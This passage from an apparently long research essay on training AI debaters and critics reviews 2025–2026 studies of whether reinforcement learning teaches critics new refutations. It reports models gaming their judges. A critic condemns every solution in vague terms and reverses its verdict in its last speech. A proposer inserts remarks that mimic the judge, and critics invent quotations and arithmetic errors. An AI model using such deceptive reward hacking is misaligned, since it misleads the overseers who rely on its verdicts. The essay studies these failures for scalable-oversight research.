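If the critic keeps missing a certain flaw, arguments that contain it keep winning, and training makes them more common. This gives the critic more chances to find a refutation, so the search can be faster. In the invented run, if the proposer comes to use the flaw in half of its arguments instead of 5%, the average wait for a refutation that the critic samples once in 10,000 attempts falls from 195 steps to about 20.

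But the proposer could also learn to disguise the flaw. If this makes the critic ten times less likely to refute each argument, the wait goes back to 195 steps. The proposer might also stop making the errors that the critic can catch, leaving the critic without practice. Irving and colleagues described this second possibility as debaters forgetting how to point out lies.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, measured how much it helps to train against a changing opponent. They trained models to write tests that expose faulty programs. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and it succeeds if the expected output is correct and the faulty program gives a different one. In the adversarial version, whenever the model could already break a program, the researchers sampled new programs from GPT-4o-mini and looked for a wrong one that passed the model's test. The table shows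 the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The hard programs are the third that the starting model was worst at breaking.

| | All faulty programs | Hard programs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed programs | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with new, harder programs | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The harder programs added about 3 points, or roughly eight of the 300 programs in the hard third. Even with up to 30 tries, the researchers found a suitable replacement only 24% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini did not learn during the experiment, so it could not develop new ways of hiding errors as a trained proposer might.

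In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to debate by training a single model both to solve programming problems and to write tests that wrong solutions fail. The model practised on wrong programs it had written in recent training steps, so the errors it had to find changed as its programming improved.

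The comparison model had learned by imitating a fixed set of solutions and successful tests. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem and used its own tests to choose one. For the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter models, choosing this way raised the share of correct answers on one benchmark by 8.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and by 5.7 after imitation. The changing errors during reinforcement learning may have contributed to the difference, but so may the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

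### Practising on easier flaws

Practice on easier flaws can make a harder refutation more likely in stages, because the critic uses the same weights for both. Suppose a critic's chance of refuting the primes argument is 1 in a million. It first practises on claims that fail at the very next case after the listed examples, and learns to test one more case. It then practises on claims about primes that fail because a number has a small factor, and learns to look for factors. Finally, it practises on claims that hold for several more cases before failing on a number whose factors are large. None of this practice uses the primes argument itself, but if each stage makes its refutation ten times as likely, the chance after all three is 1 in 1,000.

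| Practice completed | Chance of refuting the primes argument | Average wait for a refutation | Chance of seeing one in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19,500 steps | 0.03% |
| One more case | 1 in 100,000 | 1,950 steps | 0.3% |
| Small factors | 1 in 10,000 | 195 steps | 2.5% |
| Later failures, large factors | 1 in 1,000 | 20 steps | 23% |

These figures are invented, and the waits again assume 51.2 relevant rollouts per step. Before the three stages of practice, a run of a few hundred steps would almost certainly never sample the refutation. Afterward, a run would probably sample it within the first few dozen steps. Yet a researcher who drew 256 critiques before the practice and 256 after would most likely find no refutation in either set, and might conclude that the practice had achieved nothing.

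The estimated wait depends mostly on the assumption that each stage helps tenfold. If only one stage carries over, the average wait is still 1,950 steps, which is longer than most of the training runs described so far. The Manufactoria experiments, where only one of two similarly difficult practice families helped, show that this could easily happen.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a two-stage method that starts with an easier task. When they rewarded their 1.5-billion-parameter model only for tests that broke a wrong program, it received almost no reward for long periods. They therefore began by rewarding any test whose output was correct, whether or not it exposed an error. After 200 steps, about 75% of the model's tests were correct, and they switched to rewarding only those that broke a wrong program, which the model could then learn to find.

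Such a warm-up seems to matter mainly when success is very rare. When Li and colleagues rewarded only successful tests, their trained model broke 29.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 30.3% when it also received partial credit. Their starting models could already break 7% to 14% of the programs, so they had successes to learn from immediately.

In both studies, the researchers used a reference solution to check whether a test was correct, but debate is meant for questions that have none. Debate training would also need a source of easier flaws, because a proposer that has learned to avoid simple errors will not supply them. A trainer might need to collect flawed arguments separately and mix them in.

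### Better use of old refutations, or new ones

Reinforcement learning can clearly make a model better at refuting. Deng and colleagues used it to raise ARBITER's success rate at breaking faulty programs from 40.6% to 62.7%, with the same tools before and after training. Someone can accept this result and still doubt that training produces new refutations, because much of the gain came from using old abilities more often.

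On the harder contest problems, for example, the success rate rose from 46% to 79%. The model offered a failing input for 70% of the faulty programs before training and 92% afterwards. If the extra attempts had succeeded as often as the earlier ones, they would have raised the success rate to about 61%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. The rest came mostly from the model's inputs working more often. The trained model also recognised more of the correct programs, so it had not simply learned to accuse every program.

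Deng and colleagues' study does not show whether the starting model could already find the refutations that the trained model found, because they drew at most eight samples per program. Eight failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 31%, so a refutation missing from all eight samples could still be common. Xu, Zhou and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since many refutations that look absent after one attempt appear after thousands.

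Some researchers who train debaters make the optimistic argument that sampling the starting model is the wrong way to find out what training can achieve. They say that picking the best of many samples can reveal only behaviours that the original model produces with reasonable probability. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at a time and samples from the changed model, so it can gradually reach behaviours whose starting probability was close to zero. The three stages of practice above work like this, and so did the controlled experiments in which models learned tasks they had almost never solved.

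Those experiments also show that the optimistic argument depends on the critic earning rewards along the way for changes that bring it closer to the refutation. When a program checks the critic's work, a legal input or a correct output can earn such a reward. A judge that can be persuaded by forceful wording may instead reward each more forceful version of the remark about finitely many primes. Those rewards could also gradually teach the critic to write something the starting model almost never would have, but they would not lead it to the factorisation 59 × 509.

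## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning in 2026

Two groups published results in 2026 from training debaters with online reinforcement learning. In both projects, the proposer got better at mathematics and the critic learned to sound more forceful. Neither group compared the refutations its critic could write before and after training, so there is only indirect evidence about whether the critic learned new ones.

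### A critic that condemned every solution

One group trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, by having it debate itself about the harder problems in MATH. The proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic gave the final response. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, did not have access to the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

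The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than training the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but worse than training it on verified answers. With Qwen as the judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge classified almost all solutions correctly from the start, so a critic could add little. All these results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the prompts for the version without a critic.

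After about 50 training steps with the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, general terms, such as saying it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and then condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same habits appeared more slowly with the stronger judge. The researchers blame the game's rules, which always reward the critic for getting a solution rejected and let it speak last.

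The proposer could still improve because training compared its solutions with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive more reward than their group's average, so training makes them more common. A rise in the proposer's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the critic is finding real flaws.

The starting model may almost never have praised a solution and then condemned it, so the critic may have learned something new, but only a way to win without refuting anything. The critic also had few chances to learn refutations. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the starting model had largely mastered these problems before training, both as a solver and as a critic. The Qwen researchers limited each piece of text to 768 tokens, including the model's private reasoning, which made the problems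 harder.

The way the researchers grouped rollouts also added noise. Each step used 64 questions with eight complete debates per question, and they compared each critic's reward with the average for the same question. But the eight critics attacked eight different solutions. If seven solutions were correct and one was wrong, the critic given the wrong one could beat the average with almost any remark. This makes a good critique harder to distinguish from one that scored well by luck, though it does not systematically favour bad critiques.

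### The DeepMind runs

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by a Google DeepMind team in August 2026, describes training with more capable models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic on problems like those in the AIME contests. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

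The judge read each debate eight times, and each debater's reward was the fraction of readings in which the judge sided with it. If the judge sided with the proposer six times, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the two rewards always added up to 1. When training the critic, the researchers sampled several critiques of the same solution. Differences in reward therefore reflected the critiques and the judge's noise, whereas the Qwen experiment also mixed different solutions.

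In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding them. The limits did not apply to its private reasoning.

With these limits, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison pools four debate runs, three runs without a critic and only one with verified answers. The researchers note that their statistics overstate certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

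Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

Training the critic seems to have mattered. In preliminary experiments, training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and the researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This is the best hint from either project that a critic learned something useful. It does not show that the critic learned new refutations, because it may only have adjusted how often it used the ones it already had as the proposer changed, which a frozen critic cannot do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also cites an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that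 imitated training by choosing the best of several samples. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little.

### How long the critic kept improving

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that neither side is learning or that both are improving equally fast. To tell these apart in a run with a 100-word limit, the DeepMind researchers matched saved versions of the proposer against versions of the critic from slightly earlier and later in training, up to 5% of the run apart.

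Critics won more often against a fixed proposer as training went on, but the researchers saw no consistent improvement after roughly the first quarter. Proposers won increasingly often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, when validation accuracy also levelled off.

The critic could have improved during that first quarter without learning any new refutations. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A critic that stops conceding will win some debates over wrong solutions with objections it could already write. ARBITER's gains similarly came partly from attempting more refutations. The critic's most common prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it to object anyway.

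The early plateau is just as hard to interpret, because a critic also stops improving when the remaining refutations are too rare to sample or when the judge does not reward them. Comparing versions only 5% of a training run apart could also miss slow progress.

The critic came to rely mainly on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers could be complex. The objections about ambiguity sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

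The researchers print one critique that is a real refutation, from 65% of the way through training. The problem concerns positive numbers x, y and z. It defines, in effect, E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z, says that E + F = 8, and asks for the smallest possible value of EF. The proposer noted that the three fractions in E must be the roots of

t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0.

A cubic with three real roots must have a point where its slope is zero. The proposer took the smallest E that allows such a point, about 3.62, and concluded that the minimum is about 15.86. The critic replied that the cubic has only one real root at this value of E, so no suitable x, y and z exist.

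The critic was right. At that E, the curve flattens out once at a height of about 0.76 and then keeps rising, so it crosses zero only once. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The refutation fits easily within 100 words, and the judge accepted it. But a single transcript from late in training can't show how often the starting model would have written the same critique.

By design, critics also earned no reward for finding some real flaws. The judge was instructed to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a critic that finds an invalid step in a solution with the right answer should lose, even though its critique is accurate.

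In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say that the critic pointed out specific mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find against the proposer. They accept some dishonesty from the critic because they would deploy only the model's first answer. They worry more that the word limits may keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws.

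The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply brought validation accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers told both debaters to mislead it. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, while the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. Peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts. As in the Qwen experiment, a proposer could improve against a critic whose objections were often false.

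### Refutations not found and refutations not rewarded

The critic's reward levelled off early, so the DeepMind researchers tested whether the model could do better as a critic. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers in two ways.

In one experiment, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, without having to persuade anyone. It learned to classify validation problems reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and its reward rose only slowly. The researchers warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable, and suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

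A critic can fail to learn a refutation for two reasons. If it never writes the refutation, wider exploration or practice on easier flaws could help. If it writes the refutation but still loses the debate, more exploration would only produce more unrewarded refutations. The first experiment shows that the model could learn to tell which solutions were wrong, so its slow progress in the second suggests that the judge is at least part of the problem.

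The experiments do not fully separate the two explanations, because a critic can detect that an answer is wrong without being able to identify the error. It can solve the problem itself, get a different answer and reject the solution without finding the mistake. It might also have learned that the primes claim is false without being able to produce 59 × 509. Such a critic would do well in the first experiment but could still lack the refutation needed in the second. The second experiment also included correct solutions, where the critic had to persuade the judge that there was no error.

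Researchers could check this directly, without any training. They could take solutions that the critic repeatedly fails to refute, have an expert write a refutation of each, and substitute it for the critic's speech in the debate. If the judge then sides with the critic in seven of eight readings, a reward was available for a refutation the critic had not found. If the judge still sides with the proposer, finding the refutation would not have helped.

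### When a judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examined the judge's side of this problem without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms coloured grids. The paper compared debates between the proposer and a critic that was free to agree with it to debates in which only the proposer argued.

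The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
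| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the third change depends on the prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points.

The last two pairs met neither condition for a useful critic. The critic classified answers only about as well as the judge, and the judge checked the proposer's work much less often when a critic was present. Instead of testing the disagreement, the judge tended to summarise it. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more.

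A large gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not ensure that the critic helped. The critic did not help Qwen3-4B as a judge, although Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and the debater, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65%. It did help when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, even though the debater then led by only about 9 percentage points.

Where critics helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

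If either condition is missing, a refutation may win little more often than a spurious critique, so a critic can begin training with little reward for being right. A developer can measure both conditions before training begins.

### The closest measurements of trained critics

No published study of critic training appears to count the flaws a model can find in hundreds or thousands of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. Two studies report success rates with up to eight attempts.

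In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. They made the claims by removing one condition from true theorems, and a program checked each counterexample. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to find security flaws in code. The model had to identify the real cause of each flaw and recognise that a repaired version of the code no longer had it. A larger language model compared each response with the public record of the flaw.

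In both studies, the model first learned from written examples and then went through reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Counterexamples, pass@1 | Counterexamples, pass@8 | Security flaws, pass@1 | Security flaws, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 30% | 49% | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| After written examples | 35% | 64% | 15.0% | 34.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50% | 67% | 22.6% | 53.9% |

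For counterexamples, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 15 points but pass@8 by only 3, a gain within the margin of error. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The comparison is inexact because Zouak and colleagues measured pass@1 by always choosing the likeliest token and pass@8 by sampling. Training also gave each claim only about 16 rollouts. A counterexample that the model would find once in 1,000 attempts had less than a 2% chance of appearing in those rollouts, unless practice on other claims made it more likely.

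For security flaws, pass@8 rose by 19 points during reinforcement learning, more than twice as much as pass@1. But eight samples are too few to show that the model found flaws it could not find before. If training raises the chance of finding a flaw in one sample from 1% to 20%, pass@8 for that flaw rises from 8% to 83%, so the 19-point gain could come entirely from flaws the starting model already found occasionally.

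Other studies leave out even this comparison. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests that expose faulty programs. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the share of responses that exposed the fault from 62.9% to 74.1%. They drew eight responses per program but reported only the average, so the result does not show how many programs had faults the model could never expose. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy in judging the work of coding agents from 66% to 78%, but the model made one attempt per case and was scored only on its verdict. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives examples of mistakes that a critic missed before training and caught afterward, but these differences could be due to chance in a single sample.

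*AuXSpec* (2026) makes the relevant comparison in a neighbouring field, using a 27-billion-parameter model that turns a description of a program into code for checking the program's output. With up to 256 samples per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. By this measure, training expanded what the model could do at that sampling budget. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a critic.

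### A test that would settle the question

A proper test would start with arguments whose flaws the researchers already know. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 575,000 candidate false claims by removing conditions from theorems. For example, every prime greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, and 2 is the counterexample. A model could write a plausible argument for each claim, and a program could check any counterexample the critic offers.

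Some flaws should be faulty steps rather than false claims. *SPC* (2025) describes a way to plant them. A model alters one step of a correct solution, and another model tries several times to finish the problem from each version of the step. The method keeps the altered step only if at least 75% of attempts from the original succeed and every attempt from the altered one fails. This makes it likely that the error affects the final answer. Each flawed argument also needs a sound version, so that a critic cannot do well by attacking everything.

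The researchers would then draw thousands of critiques of each argument from the starting model, with the same sampling settings as in training. If 10,000 critiques of an argument all fail, the probability that any one critique succeeds is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Testing 300 arguments this way would take 3 million critiques, which would cost at most about $1,400 at the prices and length limits of the Qwen experiment, compared with about $250 for one of its 100-step training runs. *AuXSpec* suggests saving money by drawing extra samples only for the problems that no earlier sample has solved.

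Grading the critiques would be harder than sampling them. A correct verdict is weak evidence that a critique found the flaw. In a check reported in *VULPO*, DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable in 5,527 responses, but the published percentages imply that only about a third of those identified the real cause. A grader should therefore compare each critique with the known flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof-checking model this way, giving full marks for an exact match and half marks for a poor one. Partial marks may help training, but the count should include only critiques that correctly identify the flaw.

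With 10,000 critiques of each argument, even a very accurate grader can make the starting model seem able to refute every argument. If the grader wrongly approves one bad critique in 1,000, it will approve about ten for each argument. Counterexamples checked by a program largely avoid this problem. For other flaws, people would have to read the approved critiques, at least for arguments with only a few approvals. The grader could also reject any critique that applies equally well to the sound version of the argument.

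After training, the researchers would repeat the count with the same number of samples and the same grader. They should also draw a second full set of samples from the starting model. Some refutations will appear in only one of the starting model's two sets by chance, and the number that do shows how many apparent gains and losses to expect without any training.

For refutations that appear only after training, the researchers could estimate the starting model's success probability more precisely than by sampling it. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text it did not write. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of critique y, and π(y) the trained critic's. The starting model's success probability is then the average, over critiques sampled from the trained critic, of

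s(y) · π₀(y) / π(y),

where s(y) is 1 if the critique is a refutation and 0 if it is not. If the trained critic writes a certain refutation in 10% of its samples and the starting model is a million times less likely to write it, that refutation contributes 1 in 10 million to the total. In practice the estimate can be very noisy, and it will usually be too low if the starting model has other ways of refuting the argument that the trained critic rarely uses. For critics that reason before they speak, y has to include the private reasoning.

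Some kinds of flaw should appear in the test but not in training. If the critic starts refuting those too, practice on other flaws must have carried over through the shared weights. If it improves only on the kinds it practised, debate training would offer less protection against errors nobody anticipated.

The test also needs critics trained in different ways from the same starting model. One would be rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, as in an ordinary debate, and another for identifying the known flaw. A third would learn from written refutations of the training arguments. Its training data would also have to include sound arguments, because Zouak and colleagues found that a model trained only on counterexamples called 70% of true theorems false. For example, it offered the sequence xⁿ as a counterexample to a true theorem about limits of continuous functions, although that sequence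 does not converge in the way the theorem requires.

If the critic rewarded for identifying flaws learned new refutations and the critic trained on verdicts did not, the judge would be the likely obstacle. If only the critic trained on written refutations learned them, the model could learn them but reinforcement learning would have failed to find them. If none of the three critics learned them, the refutations might be beyond that model, and more exploration would probably not help.
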